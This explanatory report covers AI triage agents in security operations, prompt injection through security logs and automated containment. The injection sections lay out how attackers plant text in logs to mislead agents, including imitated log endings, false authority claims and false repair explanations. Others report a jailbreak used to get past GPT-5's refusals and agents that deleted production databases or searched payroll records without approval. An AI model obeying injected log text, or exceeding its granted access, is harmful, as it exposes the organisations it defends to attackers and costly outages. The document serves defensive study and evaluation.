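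### Why the agents closed real attacks

Empty searches were a large part of the problem. When none of an agent's searches found any records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts. ReAct closed 98.6% of them, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. The agents treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it shows only that one search found nothing.

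The habit of closing an alert when no records turn up is hard to spot because it is usually right. Across the five designs, agents that had found no records closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 real ones, so 82% of these closures were correct. In a real queue, where attacks are much rarer, that share would be higher. Some attacks leave few traces, so a better search would not have caught all 211. But on the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records more often.

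Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new records and was only reinterpreting what it already had. The two designs also erred in opposite directions, so a SOC could not simply adjust for a known bias. False escalations rose from 8 to 65 with Self-Refine, while correct escalations fell from 121 to 67 with Chain-of-Verification.

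The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing is the riskier decision. The number of searches before each decision differed by at most 25%, and in four of the designs, fewer searches found anything before a closure than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

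### The AIDA design

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four components. The components share a ledger of evidence and decisions, where entries can be added but never changed.

- The Strategist, a language model, chooses up to five searches per round and then commits to a proposed verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor, ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
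- The Adversary, also a language model, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
- The Judge, a third language model role, decides the case or orders another round, up to a limit of three. To close an alert it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

In one case, the Strategist wanted to escalate seven logins to a mail account within three minutes because they looked automated. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

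On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, mostly because 18.0% of the alerts were real. Only 12 of the escalations were false. With the same error rates, AIDA would escalate about 137 alerts a day in the SOC with 20 real alerts in 10,000, and 14% of those escalations would be real.

AIDA took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At 10,000 alerts a day, it would cost about $1,090 daily, compared with $160 for Direct-Prompt. If AIDA's advantage holds in a real SOC, the difference is small compared with the cost of a serious breach.

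### How far the result can be trusted

There is a simple way to beat AIDA on this test. According to the paper's own breakdown, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule produced a single harmless alert in the sample. A fixed rule that escalated those two kinds of alert and closed everything else would make no false escalations and miss five attack alerts:

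F1 = 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 0 false escalations + 5 misses) = 0.99

AIDA scored 0.958. Comparing it with a fixed rule is unfair, because whoever writes the rule has seen the answers and the agents had not. The rule would also work badly on a network where broken links and faulty software cause the same web errors. But the comparison shows that the sample hardly tested the most difficult part of triage, telling a real attack from a harmless event when both trigger the same detection rule. An agent inclined to escalate web errors would have done well on this sample with little investigation.

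AIDA's instructions may encourage that inclination. They tell the Strategist that for scanning, the content of the alert is often the only signal, and that a lack of supporting evidence does not make the alert harmless. This is sensible advice, and nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded attack. The five common designs used the same model and search tools as AIDA, but the paper does not list these instructions among the shared features. Some of the gap between 40.4% and 3.1% may therefore come from better instructions.

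The debate between the components explains little of that gap. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert. It never turned a closure into an escalation, so the Strategist had already proposed escalating every attack that AIDA caught. The Adversary and the Judge reduced false escalations from 43 to 12, which would matter a great deal in a busy SOC. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone scored an F1 of 0.917 and the full system 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The Strategist alone processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system.

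AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from website scanning, including all three from scans for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a failure rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is a more urgent problem than one who is still scanning.

Results from a second recorded attack are somewhat reassuring. This attack included password cracking and data theft, attack alerts were rarer, and the researchers left AIDA's instructions unchanged. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones. With so few attack alerts, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. In the one miss, the Strategist's search found only the original alert, and all three language model roles accepted that as enough.

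The study is strong evidence about how agents fail, because it includes 6,235 recorded investigations with the same model and tools. But a SOC should not expect AIDA to have a 3.1% miss rate on the SOC's own alerts.

### Newer models, real alerts and live traffic

Newer models score higher on triage, but on an easier task. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 alerts from two collections of network traffic. The alerts from one collection are split evenly between attacks and false alarms, while those from the other include only five attacks.

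| Model | Balanced set: attacks caught | Balanced set: false alarms recognized | Second set: attacks caught | Second set: false alarms recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

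GPT-5 made no errors on 80 false alarms, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.7%, which would mean about 370 false escalations a day in the example SOC. Claude's rate of 7 errors in 80 would mean about 870. The agent also received the relevant traffic file with each alert, so it never had to decide where to look, a step at which the agents in ALERT-BENCH often failed.

The models improve faster on longer investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also tested the models on 25 incidents with 229 questions in all. GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions in an average incident and fully solved three incidents, whereas Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% and solved eight. Both leading models in the study date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. A capable model may also refuse the work. GPT-5 stopped some tasks with policy errors, and the researchers made it finish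 by using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions), which a SOC can hardly depend on.

Alerts from real SOCs seem to be harder. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used recorded investigations from working SOCs, with the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. On alerts that needed action, a single agent with search tools scored an F1 of 0.66. A group of specialized agents scored 0.78 but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Like AIDA, the group separates gathering evidence from deciding, so the two studies support each other on that point. The share of false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the paper's definition of that share is unclear, so these figures cannot be applied to the example.

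The largest result from live use comes from a system without a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier at Sophos, which runs security operations for other organizations. The classifier learns from how analysts handled similar alerts, both recently and over the long term, and closes any new alert that scores low enough. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

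That rate is impressive at such a scale, but it measures agreement with Sophos's analysts. An alert they never investigated counts as harmless, so if they overlooked an attack, the classifier would be marked correct for overlooking it too. In Sophos's development data, analysts investigated 13.5% of alerts. If the live share was similar, 1.36% would come to roughly 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months, spread across many customers. Once the classifier closes a type of alert automatically, analysts also see fewer examples of it, so they have fewer chances to correct a mistake.

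### Testing a triage agent before trusting it

The best test material is the SOC's own history, including every alert from its known incidents. All alerts from one incident should be used either to tune the agent or to test it, not both. Otherwise the agent may pass the test just by recognizing an attack it was tuned on.

The tester should run the same alerts through a fixed rule that gives every alert from a given detection rule the same verdict. If the fixed rule does as well as the agent, either the test is too easy or the SOC does not need the agent for those alerts. This comparison is particularly relevant to Microsoft's agent, which skips any alert that a customer's tuning rules have already closed. Customers have to disable those rules for the alerts they want the agent to handle, and may replace a simple rule that worked.

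Testers should report misses and false escalations separately for each detection rule, and use enough attacks to support a conclusion. If an agent misses none of 100 attack alerts, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 alerts with no misses. The alerts have to come from separate attacks, since a hundred alerts from one scan are closer to a single test. Testers should also run each alert several times, because Jajodia and colleagues found that agents used different commands for similar questions even with randomness turned down, and that one wrong command could change the outcome.

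The failures in ALERT-BENCH suggest also testing the agent with searches that have been broken on purpose. The tester can disconnect a log source or rename a field, then give the agent a real attack. The agent should report the gap or escalate the alert, rather than close it because the search found nothing. The test set should also include logs containing text written to mislead the agent.

The agent then runs in shadow mode for some weeks, as a learned controller does, with its verdicts hidden until the analysts have made their own decisions. Disagreements then show mistakes by both the agent and the analysts. If analysts see the agent's verdict first, they may adopt it, and the comparison will make the agent look better than it is.

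Random spot checks alone are a poor way to find missed attacks. In the example, the tool closes about 9,881 alerts a day, of which an average of 0.6 are real attacks. An analyst who rechecks 100 random closures a day would find a missed attack about once every 165 days, so a month without finding one is almost no evidence that the tool is catching every attack. Reviewers will find more by focusing on closures where the searches found nothing or the account has wide access, and by planting harmless imitation attacks in the queue.

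The SOC has to collect these figures itself. The performance page for Microsoft's agent shows its daily activity, average triage time and computing use, none of which shows whether it missed an attack. Administrators can switch the agent on for one type of alert at a time, so they can let it close alerts of the types where it has passed testing and leave the rest to analysts.

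## Attackers' text in the logs that an AI reads

Anyone who can reach a company's website can add text to its security logs, because the logs record what visitors send. A language model that reads those logs therefore reads some text written by attackers, who can word it as an instruction. In experiments, such text has led models to summarize attacks as routine traffic and agents to propose repairs that would have let the attacker in.

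### Why evidence can carry instructions

In prompt injection, an attacker usually hides instructions in a web page or document and waits for someone's AI to open it. In a SOC, the logging system delivers the attacker's text to the AI. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request. A login service records the username in every failed attempt, even if no such account exists. Mail systems keep headers that are partly written by the sender. The SOC can't stop recording these fields, because analysts need them to recognize an attack. Microsoft's triage agent is exposed in the same way when it handles emails that users report as suspicious, since an attacker may have written the whole message.

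In the password spray example, the attacker could add one more failed login whose username is a sentence addressed to the AI. LevelBlue, a security company, used an attempted username to make an AI summary give the wrong source address for a login. In another LevelBlue scenario, the injected text wrongly blames a payroll workstation, so that analysts investigate it while the attack continues elsewhere. *Poisoning the SOC* (Seymour) also describes attacks meant to stop the AI from reaching any conclusion or to turn its tools against the company. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for injecting text into the data that agents read.

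### From a web request to a wrong summary

The steps below follow an example from Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, as it would unfold in a working SOC.

1. An attacker sends a web request containing an SQL injection, which is a database command disguised as ordinary input. They add text that imitates the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict that the entry is harmless.
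2. The web server records the requested address in full, including the added text.
3. The SOC's software copies the entry into a prompt, below its own instructions, and asks a model for a summary.
4. The model treats the imitation as the real end of the evidence and adopts the verdict.
5. The analyst reads that the entry "shows routine application traffic", although the database command is plainly visible in the log.

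Blocking the request at the firewall does not prevent this if the firewall still logs the request. The failure happens at step 4, because the model receives the SOC's instructions and the attacker's text as one continuous sequence. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that a language model has no structural mechanism for separating them.

### Which injected text works

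Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three tasks: labeling log entries, summarizing them and recommending a response. They used 200 synthetic entries for each combination of task, injection and defense. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, and each of the 120 contained one of four kinds of injected text:

- Direct override: a command to ignore earlier instructions.
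- False authority: a claim that someone senior in the SOC has approved the entry.
- Imitated structure: a fake end to the log or a finished verdict, as in the example above.
- Disguised encoding: a command formatted to resemble encoded data.

The table shows the success rate of whichever kind worked best. Marking means putting tags around each field and telling the model that the contents are data, not instructions.

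| Task | No defense | Marking | Marking and a keyword filter | Marking and fixed output forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarize it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Without a defense, injected text that claimed false authority hid 68% of the attacks in the labeling task, and text that imitated structure misled the model in 96% of the summaries. Direct overrides never hid an attack from the labeler and misled the model in at most 15% of summaries. Disguised encoding never worked, which suggests that the model rarely missed an attack unless the injected text influenced it.

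Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% without a defense to 11.8% with fixed output forms. But an attacker has no reason to use the two kinds that rarely work, and for false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. Fixed forms protected labels less well than marking alone did, because a model limited to a few permitted labels can still choose the wrong one.

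Misleading summaries are hard to detect automatically. When the attackers' text imitated structure and no defense was in place, the misleading summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. None explicitly labeled the attack as benign, so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed them all.

These rates apply to one old model reading artificial logs. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published results. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended labeler, but the real figure was 0%. Their own figures could become outdated just as quickly.

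### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026), the best comparison of models, gave eight models cloud logs containing false repair instructions. The agents could issue commands to investigate and fix problems, but the test software intercepted them all. *LogJack* tested each model five times on each of 32 injected texts. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Ran the injected command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection |
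|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 72% |

Noticing an injection did not always prevent harm. Sonnet never ran the attacker's command, but in 19% of trials it ran a dangerous command of its own. It ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the injected text probably influenced it. Gemini once removed the obviously malicious part of a command and ran the rest. Telling the agents to report findings without fixing anything cut the rate at which they ran the injected command to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran it in 30% of trials.

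Despite its score of zero, Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable to an attack that the security company Tenet demonstrated in August 2026. In the attack, a firewall logs a blocked request, and an AI agent that later reviews the log changes the victim's domain settings so that its traffic goes to the attacker. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, but its result shows why a model that resists 32 fixed texts may not resist text tailored to another setup. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet also had one AI refine an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept.

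Attack success rates vary widely even when the AI only analyzes logs. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 83.4% against three commercial models without defenses and 8.4% with layered defenses. In *The blind sentinel*, which tested a SOC summarizer with five open models, attacks succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs. These tests differ in wording, model and software, so a SOC cannot infer its own risk from any of them.

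An attacker can also try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Someone attacking a public website can easily send 200 requests, although each one adds a log entry that the SOC could notice.

### False explanations that agents accepted

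Companies also use agents to diagnose and repair faults in their IT systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents rely on telemetry, meaning logs, measurements and records of how requests move through a system. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that an outsider with no special access could influence them:

1. The attacker explores the public website and chooses a harmful repair, such as downgrading the database to a version with a known flaw.
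2. They send faulty requests containing a false explanation for the errors and the harmful repair. The application logs this text.
3. The errors trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs, accepts the explanation and proposes the repair. If a person or another program carries it out, the attacker can exploit the new weakness.

The researchers tested two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The harmful repairs were downgrading software, weakening a security setting and adding an attacker's software source. Over 180 trials, the agents proposed the attacker's repair about 90% of the time. The more robust design running on GPT-4.1 still did so in 82% of trials. The hotel service was the hardest to attack because outsiders' text entered its telemetry only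 through web addresses, where encoding garbled it.

Ten standard injection phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, all failed against the setup that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of those trials, the agent recognized the text as malicious. The false explanations worked better because the agent could accept them as an easy answer to the question it was already investigating, without abandoning its task. Filters from Microsoft and Meta missed all of these explanations, and a third filter missed 85%.

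Human approval may be a weaker safeguard here than it seems, because some agents made the false explanation more convincing by adding accurate details, such as the exact version of the server software. Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would accept these proposals.

### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defense, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, a program sends a harmless marker word through every input it can find in the application, then searches the telemetry for that word to identify the fields that outsiders can write in. In operation, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same contents.

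AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their experiments. It had little effect on ordinary work. Over 36 runs on fault-finding tasks, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defense and 18 times without it. But AIOpsShield can miss a field that the setup did not find, or text with no regular structure, and it cannot protect other inputs, such as a tool that an attacker has compromised.

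The defense also assumes that an agent rarely needs outsiders' text to solve a problem. That is reasonable for a broken server but often wrong in a SOC. The password spray would still be detectable after the replacement, because the logs would show failed logins for thirty-four different labels from one address. An SQL injection would not, because AIOpsShield would remove the text that contains the attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI in SOCs too, but their defense would need changes there. One option is to run conventional detection rules on the original text and give the model only the result, such as "matches an SQL injection pattern".

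### What each defense guarantees

A defense that stops most attacks in a test may fail once the attacker changes the wording, so it is useful to ask what each defense guarantees no matter what the attacker writes.

| Defense | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marking log text as untrusted | Nothing, although it often lowers the success rate | The model follows the text anyway |
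| Filtering suspicious phrases | The listed phrases do not reach the model | The attacker rewords the text |
| Fixed output forms | The answer is one of the permitted ones | The model chooses the wrong one |
| Separating reading from acting | The part that reads attackers' text cannot use tools | It passes a false finding to the part that acts |
| Machine-checkable evidence before inaction | No alert closes on the model's word alone | The attacker creates false alarms or corrupts the data used for the check |

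Filters perform especially badly on logs. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 injected texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside their log entries. An attacker can also split an instruction across several entries so that no single entry looks suspicious. Karanjai and colleagues succeeded with this method 76.4% of the time.

Developers can also train models to resist injected text, but a resistant model may discard the text instead of treating it as data. The University of Illinois paper *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) measured both effects on tasks such as translation and counting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the injected text in 85% of cases but kept the content it needed in only 68%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 74% and 83%. In a SOC, such a model could leave a suspicious sentence out of a summary without telling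 the analyst, who would want to see it. Further training made one model discard less text without making it much easier to manipulate, so the tradeoff may not be permanent.

Splitting an AI system into a part that reads and a part that acts works only if the reading part cannot pass free text to the acting part. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, one agent read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A second agent accepted that finding and ran the fix. A safer design would have the reading part fill in fixed fields, such as an alert type and an account name, and have ordinary software check that the account exists and is connected to the alert.

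Pandey and Bhujang proposed the last defense in the table but did not test it. Suppose an agent concludes that an SQL injection alert can be closed because the request came from the company's own vulnerability scanner. An ordinary program then checks that the source address is on the list of scanners and that the time matches the scan schedule. If either check fails, the alert goes to an analyst, so an attacker cannot get it closed just by putting a false claim of an authorized scan in the log.

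This defense would give analysts more work. If such checks confirmed a harmless explanation for 9,000 of 10,000 daily alerts, analysts would still have to review the other 1,000, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. The checks also would not stop an attacker from making harmless events look serious to waste analysts' time. But wrongly closing a real alert usually does more harm, so a SOC that lets AI close alerts should put this defense first and add marking and filters to it.

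### Whether the problem can be solved

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Software can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to a database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

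David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also endorses the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading web logs would have the privileges of an anonymous visitor and could not close an alert. The Record notes that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

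Newer models appear to resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and neither test measured how well the model handles security logs.

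Another approach, used in Google DeepMind's CaMeL design, is to build protection around the model, with established security methods controlling where data can go and what it can affect. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't "just throw more AI at the problem". CaMeL supports the NCSC's position more than it contradicts it, and David C's post cites the same research. Better models should make successful attacks rarer, but a SOC still has to limit the damage when one succeeds.

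### Similar text fields in plants

Plants also store free text that a language model might read. Operators type comments when they acknowledge alarms and leave notes for the next shift. Technicians describe repairs in maintenance records, and engineers write sensor descriptions. Some text also comes from outsiders. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists support tickets and vendor bulletins among the places where attackers could put text.

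Fewer people can write to a maintenance record than to a web log, so an attacker usually needs a stolen account, a compromised contractor or access to the office network. But maintenance records last for years, and a model may retrieve a false note long after the intruder has gone. Suppose an attacker adds a note to a pump's history saying that engineers have approved ignoring its vibration warnings. A maintenance assistant could repeat this to a planner, who then cancels an inspection. The note could also fool a planner who read it directly, but they would have more reason to question it if they could see who wrote it and when. The assistant should show the original note with its author and date, and ordinary software should check that the approval exists in the plant's engineering records.

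The experiments described here used IT systems, so their success rates do not apply directly to plants. The risk remains even with a one-way data link, because a false note can leave the plant with the sensor readings and mislead the people who follow the model's advice.

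## Letting AI isolate machines and repair flaws

The harm an AI agent causes when it reaches a wrong conclusion depends on what it is allowed to do. An agent that can isolate machines or change software can stop an attack in seconds, but it can stop the company's own work just as quickly. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete a company's live database and the backups stored with it.

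### Four actions and how to undo them

| Action | How to undo it | What it breaks if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Send a release command through the security software, which normally keeps its own connection to the machine | The employee's work, or every service the machine provides to others |
| Disable an account | Enable it again and restart whatever was using it | One person's access, or automatic jobs such as the payroll run |
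| Change a firewall rule | Restore the previous rule | All other traffic that the new rule blocks |
| Install a patch | Reinstall the old version and, if the patch changed stored data, restore a backup | The software's behavior on every machine that received the patch |

Undoing an action often depends on something the action may have broken. If a new firewall rule blocks the administrators' own connection, someone has to walk to the firewall and plug in a cable. A machine that no longer starts after a patch cannot download the old version.

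### When to isolate without asking

Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, A the loss that isolating a compromised machine avoids, and D the cost of isolating a healthy one. Isolation is worthwhile on average if

p × A > (1 − p) × D

Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (A + D) > D, so the rule is

isolate if p > D / (A + D)

The table applies the rule to two machines, with invented amounts.

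| Machine | D | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 200 / 20,200 = 1% |
| Production controller | $500,000 | $2 million | 500,000 / 2,500,000 = 20% |

In the earlier triage example, 16% of the escalated alerts were real. That rate is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but not a controller, even though correctly isolating a controller saves 100 times as much.

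Isolating a laptop for every escalated alert would still disrupt about 100 healthy laptops a day, at a cost of $20,000. If the 19 real alerts came from 19 separate attacks, the SOC would avoid losses of $380,000. If all 19 came from one attack that would have cost $20,000, the SOC would only break even. It should therefore estimate A per attack, not per alert.

The rule also compares isolation with doing nothing, whereas the usual alternative is to ask an analyst. If an analyst would decide within 12 minutes, A should include only the damage the attacker could do in those 12 minutes. If that damage is $1,000, the laptop's threshold rises to 200 / 1,200, or 17%, and the average escalated alert no longer justifies automatic isolation. At 3 a.m., with nobody on duty until 8 a.m., most of the $20,000 is at stake, so the threshold is close to 1% again. A SOC could reasonably let its agent isolate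 laptops at night but require approval during the day.

### Where the formula fails

A plant should not use the formula to decide cases in which people could be hurt. Suppose one in 1,000 wrongful isolations of the controller would kill an operator, and the company values a life at $10 million. This adds only $10,000 to D and moves the threshold from 20% to 20.3%, because the formula averages the death with 999 wrongful isolations that kill no one. Functional safety instead limits how often a dangerous event may happen. A plant should first rule out every action that could endanger people, then apply the formula to the actions that remain.

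The formula also needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of the machines scored at 30% really are compromised. Suppose a detector gives controllers a score of 30% when only 3% of them are compromised. The agent isolates them, and each isolation loses an average of

0.97 × $500,000 − 0.03 × $2,000,000 = $425,000

The same error would be harmless for laptops, because 3% is still above their threshold. Calibration is hardest to check for controllers, because few plants have ever had a compromised one to compare the scores with. If a language model writes that it is 90% confident, the SOC also has little reason to trust that number until it has compared many such statements with the outcomes.

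Attackers can also raise a healthy machine's score by planting evidence against it, as in LevelBlue's payroll workstation scenario. If the agent isolates machines automatically, planted evidence is enough to shut one down.

### When one error repeats on every machine

The formula treats each machine separately, but an automated system can make the same mistake on all of them. If each employee lost only a few hours, at a cost of $200 each, wrongly isolating 10,000 laptops would cost $2 million. But if technicians had to repair each laptop by hand and could manage 120 an hour, the last employee would wait about 83 hours.

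The clearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which did not involve AI. The security company sent a faulty file of detection settings to Windows machines running its software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The file made the software read a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the file because of a bug.

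CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. The company released new versions of its software in stages, but sent detection settings to all customers at once so they could recognize new attacks quickly. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed.

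A company that runs the same AI agent across its whole network takes a similar risk. If the agent mistakes a log entry from a harmless software update for a sign of an attack, it may isolate every machine that installs the update.

### Damage that AI agents have already done

The nine-second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its recent backups.

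PocketOS's founder blamed Railway more than the agent. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume as the data, and issued access keys that worked in both the test and live environments. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. PocketOS at first had to work from a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the data.

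Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder reports that Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system in December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes the cause, blaming misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It adds that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can make a bad choice and still need excessive permissions to carry it out. Amazon's explanation is more useful to a company deciding what an agent may do, because permissions are easier to fix than a model's judgment.

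Other cases follow the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells products that control AI agents, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. That count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agents were running. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents left their test environments.

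Agents that defend networks can have excessive access too. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes how a financial company's AI analyst searched payroll and personnel records during a phishing investigation. Nobody had approved that access. According to Patel, pilot projects often give an agent broad permissions that nobody later reviews, so the agent may still have them when it starts isolating machines.

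### Learned defenses for plants

Two research designs from 2026 let a learned program adjust a plant's network defenses while a separate check blocks unsafe actions. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) presents ADS-OT, which combines weak signals, such as a login at an odd hour and unusual commands from an engineer's computer, into an estimate of how likely an attack is. A program trained by reinforcement learning then proposes a response, such as recording remote sessions or requiring a second login step.

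A safety shield, which is independent of the learned program, checks each proposal against fixed rules. The rules prohibit active scans of fragile PLCs, unauthorized changes to safety systems, and changes to network zones during an emergency without prior approval. If a proposal breaks a rule, the shield substitutes a safe action, such as making no change. Penalizing unsafe actions in the program's reward would be weaker, because it only makes them less likely.

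The program can choose only from a catalogue of actions that states each action's target, side effects, maximum duration, required approval and how to reverse it. The catalogue could include "increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" but not "block suspicious traffic".

Ghanem compared ADS-OT with three other strategies in 1,000 simulated attacks on a small factory.

| Strategy | Attacks that reached the process | Average time to containment | False alarms a day |
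|---|---|---|---|
| Existing defenses | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Extra monitoring at key points | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Fixed thresholds that trigger responses | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 |

All four strategies obeyed the same safety rules, so the comparison measures the value of adapting the defenses, not of the shield. The simulation also assumed reliable data from the gateways and workstations. Even so, containment took an average of 90 minutes, while Booz Allen's models reached a control network in 16. The two measurements start at different points, since Ghanem's includes the attacker's early steps, but ADS-OT may still be too slow for the fastest attackers.

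*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different defense, which keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's equipment so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. A badly timed change can delay or lose a command while a valve is moving. BALLAST therefore uses a digital twin, a model that predicts how the plant will behave, to forecast the effect of each change over the next 10 seconds. If the forecast shows the plant coming too close to a safety limit, BALLAST keeps the current addresses.

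The level in one of the simulated tanks must stay between 500 and 800 mm. BALLAST narrows this range at each end by 30 mm as a safety margin and by about 11 mm for forecast errors, so it allows an address change only if the forecast level stays between roughly 541 and 759 mm. After a change, it keeps the old addresses valid for another 16 milliseconds so that messages already on their way can arrive.

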